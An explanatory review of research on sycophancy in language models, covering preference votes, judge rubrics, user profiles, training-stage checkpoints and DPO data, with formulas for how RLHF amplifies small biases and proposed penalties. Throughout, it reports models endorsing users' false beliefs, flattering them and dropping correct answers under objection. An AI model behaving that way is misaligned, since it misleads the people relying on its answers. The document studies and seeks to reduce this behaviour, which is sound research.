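A small margin can mean that voters care little about agreement, or that they seldom see two answers that differ in it. Counting only the pairs that do differ separates these explanations. In those pairs, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also labelled each answer as inappropriately agreeable or not. In 10.9 per cent of Arena pairs, only the preferred answer had this fault, and in 8.8 per cent, only the rejected answer did. When exactly one answer had the fault, then, voters chose that answer 55 per cent of the time. The figure is 58 per cent for HH-RLHF and 50 per cent for Community Alignment. These percentages are a better guide to what a reward model will learn than the 2-point difference across all Arena pairs, because pairs in which both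 answers had the fault, or neither did, can't teach the model how to score it.

Voters reacted more strongly to the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right. When exactly one of two Arena answers did this, voters chose it only 26 per cent of the time. That preference is reasonable, but a reward model may learn from it that disagreement is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about datasets where many user claims are valid.

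All of these results depend on an automatic grader. It matched the majority vote of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 test answers, and in the other 24 it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. Grading with two other models gave the same overall direction in every dataset, but any two of the three graders agreed only 54 to 61 per cent of the time on which answer in a pair was more validating, or whether the two were equal. If these errors are random, they pull the percentages towards 50, and the true preference for agreement is somewhat stronger than measured.

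The researchers' employer, Meta, is another reason for caution. It has trained chatbots on users' reactions, so it benefits if human votes are found to contribute little to sycophancy. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best, and the paper recommends the kind of broad recruitment it used. On the other hand, they published the unfavourable Arena figure and the code. The main problem is that they emphasise small overall margins, which readers can check against the paper's tables.

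### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for other sources of sycophancy, including the rubric that a developer gives an LLM judge. From a catalogue of values found in real conversations with AI, they picked 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote rubrics for these values without any mention of sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

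They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on each rubric and on an opposite rubric that played down the same value. They then tested the models on messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of their answers, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9 per cent for a model trained with a neutral judge.

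The gap of about 3 points is small, but it was positive for all 20 values. It had grown from 1.7 points after 500 steps and was still growing when training ended. For 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that a well-intended rubric can increase sycophancy without any human votes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Information about the user had a larger effect and required no training. The researchers gave 14 finished models the same test messages, with or without a paragraph describing the imaginary person who had sent them. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.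 When such a conversation came between the description of the sender and the message, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.4 points.

This could help explain why OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. But the people in the experiment were synthetic, and their profiles were tidier and more relevant to the question than most real users' histories. One of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as a grader. A finished model may respond to a profile this way because of its earlier preference tuning, so human votes could still be part of the cause.

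### How a small bias grows

Training can magnify voters' slight preference for unwarranted agreement, just as it can magnify an LLM judge's slight preference for its own style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the other 60 per cent. Voters prefer agreement to correction in 55 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement scores log(55/45), or 0.20, higher than correction. If tuning reaches the optimum under a KL penalty with weight β, it multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, from 0.67 to 4.96, and the tuned model agrees in 83 per cent of its answers.

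In general, for two types of answer,

new odds = old odds × (votes for agreement / votes for correction)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, tuning raises the 55–45 vote ratio to the tenth power. The reward model has learned the voters' preference accurately, and more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the split. The amplification happens because the objective rewards high-scoring answers rather than matching the proportions in which people voted for them.

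The result depends heavily on the penalty and on how often the model agreed before tuning. With β = 0.5, the model would agree in 50 per cent of its answers, and with β = 1 in 45 per cent. If it had agreed in only 1 per cent before tuning, β = 0.1 would raise this to 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues point out that tuning has little to amplify when a model is confident in its answer whatever the user believes.

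The example assumes that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another. The paper's general result allows the scores to vary:

new odds = old odds × m_agree / m_correct

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. Sycophancy increases when m_agree is larger than m_correct. With a strong penalty, this happens roughly when agreeing answers have the higher average score. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent, which are especially charming, score 2. Corrections have the higher average score, so with β = 1 agreement falls from 40 to 35 per cent. With β = 0.1, the charming answers make m_agree much larger than m_correct, and agreement rises above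 99.9 per cent.

A strong preference on a few pairs can also outweigh a weak majority on the rest. If agreement wins by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but loses by 99 to 1 in the tenth, voters choose it 54 per cent of the time overall. Yet its average score is about 0.09 points lower than correction's, so light tuning would make the model less sycophantic. The overall vote share is therefore only a rough guide to what training will do.

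The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them as well as possible, and tuning that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, and over-optimization can push the result in either direction. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. With that value, the example would give over 99.9 per cent agreement, so the formula is better treated as a limit than as a prediction of what real training will produce.

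Shapira and colleagues suggest that voters may favour agreement with a false belief because it feels kinder or because they hold the same belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Arena fits this idea, but HH-RLHF has the larger overall margin, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for a fair test.

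### Evidence from reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

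They next drew several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as they drew more answers, and on the others it fell. The theory predicts this, but selecting by a score would be expected to bring out what the score favours. It is more informative that the preference carried over between models, since they had measured it on another model's answers. The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it does not show whether the preference came from human voters.

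The effect differs in direction from prompt to prompt, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall under the same reward model. An average over all prompts could show little change even if the model became much more sycophantic on a third of them.

### Cancelling the bias with a penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents tuning from increasing such agreement is

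λ = max(0, β · log(m_agree / m_correct))

In the example with 55–45 votes, λ is 0.1 · log(7.4), or 0.20 points, which cancels the voters' preference. The tuned model then agrees in 40 per cent of its answers, as it did before tuning. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Shapira and colleagues prove that their model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinarily tuned model among all those that meet this condition. The penalty changes the balance between agreement and correction but not the model's preferences among different corrections, so the model should keep most of what it learned from tuning.

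It also keeps the sycophancy that the model started with. A developer who wanted less than 40 per cent would need a larger penalty. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests one value for all prompts with false beliefs. The developer must then tell when a belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Both are hard if the user only hints at a belief or the answer agrees by leaving something out, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

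Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy among the highest-scoring answers. OpenAI did something loosely similar when it used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5. Neither case tests Shapira and colleagues' main claim for their method, that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

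### Weak votes and strong effects

The table applies Shapira and colleagues' formula to figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. For pairs in which exactly one answer was inappropriately agreeable, it shows how often voters chose that answer. It then shows what share of a model's answers would be inappropriately agreeable after ideal tuning, if the share started at 40 per cent.

| Dataset | Chosen by voters | After tuning, β = 0.5 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
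|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 50% | 41% | 44% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 51% | 85% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 56% | 94% |

A signal that is weak on average can therefore have a strong effect after training. The 2-point margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report for inappropriate agreement in Arena and HH-RLHF would be enough to make a lightly penalized model sycophantic most of the time. The calculation also supports their view that the choice of dataset matters, because almost the same procedure with Community Alignment's votes would change the model very little.

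The percentages in the last two columns are not predictions for any real model. They assume that all voters and prompts are alike and that agreement alone explains the voters' preference. In Arena, longer and warmer answers also win more votes, so if agreeable answers tend to be longer or warmer, style accounts for some of the 55 per cent. A model trained on the votes might then become wordier or friendlier without endorsing more false beliefs.

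Training on preference pairs can greatly change how often a model validates users. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs that favoured validation only where people had also given it. On advice questions, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did before training, and 12 points less often than people did afterwards. The same method failed to stop the model from accepting users' framing. Because the pairs were consistent by design, the experiment shows the effect of a clear signal, but not of a faint one such as a 55 to 45 vote.

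To measure how much of a model's sycophancy comes from its voters, researchers could train one model on the original votes and another on the same votes with the preference for agreement removed. None of these studies included that comparison, so the best available evidence comes from checkpoints saved during real training, which show whether agreement increases during preference tuning or was already there.

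## Which stage of training makes a model agree?

Three studies from 2026 tested checkpoints from successive stages of training to find out when models start to agree too readily. Yang, Zehr and colleagues argued in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference tuning begins. The other two studies found that the stage depends on the kind of agreement and on which models wrote the preference data.

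### Three models after each stage

Yang and colleagues tested Ai2's Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which have 8, 7 and 3 billion parameters. Every checkpoint took three tests:

- *SycEval* asks questions about mathematics and medicine. If the model answers correctly, it faces objections that name a wrong answer, some of which claim expertise or cite an invented paper. Half of them follow the model's answer, and half appear in a new prompt ahead of the question. The score is the share that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
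- In the opinion test that Anthropic developed in 2022, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree about half the time.
- ELEPHANT is the test of social sycophancy described earlier. The score averages four of its measures of validation, hedging and framing.

| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
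|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

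After instruction tuning, every model already scored at least 92 per cent of what it later scored after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four were in OLMo 3.

The 92 per cent figure understates the effect of the later stages because it includes agreement the base model already showed. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose by 21.4 points between the base and final models, and preference tuning accounts for 7.2 of those points, or about a third.

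OLMo 3's largest rise on that test, from 81.8 to 93.5, came later still, during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). This stage mainly rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a sum. Yang and colleagues could not look for a cause in the data because Ai2 released the prompts and rewards for this stage but not the model's answers.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Between instruction tuning and the final model, OLMo 3's SycEval score rose from 47 to 61 per cent on mathematics but fell from 87 to 82 per cent on medicine. The ELEPHANT average leaves out three of the test's seven measures of open-ended answers, and some of the largest changes were on those three. One covers posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Preference tuning made models avoid clear guidance on these posts more often,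 by 18 points for OLMo 3 and 16 points for Tülu 3. It also made OLMo 3 accept the posters' framing 17 points less often. Averaging all seven measures would turn Tülu 3's small fall into a rise of 1.5 points and reduce OLMo 3's rise to 1.2 points, so preference tuning still has little effect overall.

Instruction tuning had its clearest effect on validation. On general advice questions, the base models validated the user in 37 to 47 per cent of their coherent answers, compared with 65 to 84 per cent after instruction tuning and 19 per cent for people. The base model figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the answers were coherent, but the increase is large and appears in all three models. It probably occurs because the training examples show a habitually supportive assistant.

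### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

To find out which data was responsible, Yang and colleagues examined the models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They looked for a *direction*, meaning a consistent pattern of change in those numbers, that goes with sycophancy:

1. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and ran the model on each one twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the answer that disagrees. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the direction, v.
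2. They added multiples of v to the activations while the model answered 20 new prompts. In one of these, the user has bet money that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth. If v captures sycophancy, adding it should make the answers more sycophantic.
3. They ran the model on samples of its own training data and gave each example x the score

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the example's answer, μ is the average over all the sampled data, and v̂ is v rescaled to length one. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average.

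The second step worked for two of the models. GPT-4.1 mini rated the models' answers from 0 to 100, and with the change, SmolLM3's rating rose from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42. OLMo 3's rating rose only from 27 to 28, so its data scores are less trustworthy.

| Model | Average score of instruction data | Average score of preference data | Instruction examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
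| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

The two kinds of data scored about equally in SmolLM3, and each scored higher than the other in one of the remaining two models. But all three models were trained on far more instruction examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were instruction data. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophantic examples in a model's training probably come from instruction tuning.

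The direction may respond to a friendly tone as well as to agreement. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of generated school maths problems. In one, the model works out the cost of Mr. Johnson taking his three children to the swimming pool, which involves no flattery. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

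A preference dataset's average score is also a poor measure of what a model learns from it. DPO trains on the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, so swapping the two labels throughout the dataset would reverse what the model learns without changing the average. In all three families, chosen answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than rejected ones, so the preference data pushed the models along this direction, even in Tülu 3, where the data's average score was close to zero.

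### Influence and firmness

In October, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. A count of changed answers mixes the two together. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each a base model and versions tuned from it: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there were four base models.

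Each test was a multiple-choice question, shown with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model and calculated

lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The suggested answer can replace the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In Llama 3.1, the plain claim "I think the answer is B" produces a push of 2 to 4. The 70-billion-parameter base model typically has a lead of 2.1 over the runner-up, and the 8-billion-parameter tuned model has a lead of 5.9. Suppose B is the runner-up and the claim produces a push of 3 in both:

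- The base model's lead falls from 2.1 to −0.9. Its own answer goes from 8 times as probable as B to less than half as probable, so the model switches to B.
- The tuned model's lead falls from 5.9 to 2.9. Its own answer goes from about 365 times as probable as B to 18 times as probable, so the model keeps it.

The claim influenced both models equally, but counting changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic. Post-training, meaning all the tuning after the base model, made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy on most question sets changed by only a few points. A firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

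Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims before and after tuning, across five model lineages and four question sets, for a total of 200 cases. In 196 of these, the claim that had the stronger effect before tuning also had the stronger effect afterwards. The researchers conclude that this deference comes from pretraining.

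However, much of the effect comes from mentioning an option at all, rather than from deference to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's opinion did. Base models deferred only weakly, with a professor's opinion or the user's own adding about one point to the effect of that neutral sentence. Tuning raised this to between two and four points in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 lineage.

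### Giving way to an objection

The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. The base models mostly abandoned 20 per cent or less of their answers in each fifth, and almost none in the firmest. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest.

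Naming a wrong answer was more effective. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, tuned models followed it on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right. When it came after they had answered, they followed it on 61 to 100 per cent. For most of them, firm answers were no longer much less likely to change. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter, so tuning does not have to produce this behaviour.

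These results are less certain for base models, which were never trained to hold a conversation. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so the researchers left it out. They also cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare objection. Small changes in how researchers present a conversation to a base model may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

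The distinction between the two behaviours helps explain conflicting results in earlier work. Anthropic's 2022 study found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions stated in the prompt, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A later study measured how assistants responded to objections and found that tuning made them give way more. The distinction does not explain why the blogger nostalgebraist found almost no sycophancy when rerunning part of Anthropic's opinion test on OpenAI's base models in 2023.

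### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Models already give way to objections after instruction tuning, but preference tuning can make them do so much more often. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer correctly. They followed each answer with one of 11 objections. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after instruction tuning and 32 per cent after preference tuning with DPO. The rate stayed about the same after RLVR, the next stage.

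Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model at the same stage. The type of objection may explain much of the difference. SycEval's objections always name a wrong answer, which makes a model more likely to give way, and OLMo 3 was already giving way to 60 per cent of them before DPO. Blank and colleagues used objections that name no alternative, so the model started from a much lower rate.

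OLMo 3's preference data has two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. In the other, the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model usually writes better answers. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase.

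The Qwen pairs contain a difference that no individual example reveals. When Blank and colleagues gave the two Qwen models the same test, the large one gave way 22.5 times as often as the small one. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the DPO reward that best separates them is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer is under the first model than under the second. The researchers therefore predicted that the trained model's sycophancy would follow

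log(s_chosen / s_rejected)

where s is the rate at which each of the two source models gives way. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models, and this quantity explained 76 per cent of the variation.

A developer checking the pairs themselves for flattery would probably have approved them. Only 4 per cent contain more than one exchange, and the researchers found none in which the assistant wrongly gives way to an objection. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6 per cent of the time, far less often than in the human votes discussed earlier.

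It is less clear that sycophancy itself passes from one model to the other. Larger models tended to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the formula may partly reflect the gap in ability. Six of the 11 objections also include an order, such as "Correct yourself immediately." A model that learns to follow instructions more closely may obey such orders more often, even if it has not learned to agree more.

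The strongest evidence that the data matters more than the stage comes from Tülu 3. Its original preference tuning slightly reduced how often the model gave in to users, and the other two studies also found a reduction. When Blank and colleagues kept the same starting model and prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen models, preference tuning more than doubled the rate.

SmolLM3 fits this account less well. Preference tuning lowered its SycEval score, even though one of its two preference datasets, judging by the dataset's name, contains answers from the same two Qwen models. That dataset was for SmolLM3's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off for their tests, so any effect may have been limited to that mode.

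### What this implies for products trained on votes

These preference datasets were made by AI and contain no users' votes. GPT-4o judged most of Tülu 3's pairs, GPT-4.1 judged about half of OLMo 3's, and the Qwen pairs had no judge. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's data alongside its own Qwen pairs. The studies therefore show how such data affected a few small open models. They do not test how training on thumbs-up ratings affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, or how training on Arena votes would affect a model.

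As a preliminary check on human preferences, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of replies that Reddit users had voted on. The preferred reply scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher on the sycophancy direction, less than half the gap in most of the models' own preference data. This suggests a weak preference for whatever the direction measures, but they did not train a model on the Reddit votes, and a weak preference can still have a large effect after tuning.

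A second problem is that many of the answers in the open instruction mixtures came from models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. If those preferences made GPT-4 sycophantic, a model trained to imitate its answers could become sycophantic before its own preference tuning begins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

In Tülu 3's instruction data, two sets of conversations written by people, OpenAssistant and No Robots, scored −0.020 and −0.012 on the sycophancy direction, while WildChat, with answers from OpenAI's models, scored 0.008. This is weak evidence that answers from models are more sycophantic, because differences in writing style explain part of the gap. A better test would tune two copies of a base model, one on answers written by people and the other on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts.

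OLMo 3's later pretraining data included Tülu 3's instruction examples as ordinary text, along with reasoning written by other tuned models. Some of the agreement in the base model's score could therefore have come from training on assistants' responses.

### Changing the data

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed further tuning on artificial examples as a remedy. Anthropic used a similar idea when it wrote artificial relationship problems for Claude. Both methods further train a model that may already be sycophantic.

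Blank and colleagues instead tested changes to OLMo 3's preference data, starting each time from the instruction-tuned model.

| Preference data | How often the model gave way |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All pairs | 32% |
| Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | Under 22% |
| Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected answers swapped | 0.6% |
| All pairs except the 60,000 that a filter linked most closely to the behaviour | No clear reduction |

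Swapping the labels nearly eliminated sycophancy, but few developers would want to do it because it trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The filter's failure is more surprising, because the same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent by discarding 30,000 pairs. Training on a random sample of 75,000 Qwen pairs produced the full effect on sycophancy, so a developer could discard more than 70 per cent of the dataset and see no improvement.

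Training a model to imitate only the chosen answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO, so switching to one of them would not help. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. To do this, they suggest having a judge choose from a large, varied pool, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3.

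That would not remove what a model learned from its instruction data. Yang and colleagues recommend selecting data more carefully from pretraining onwards, but they did not train a model on data chosen this way. Using their scores to select the data would also be risky, because the highest-scoring examples in Tülu 3, which a developer would discard first, are school arithmetic.
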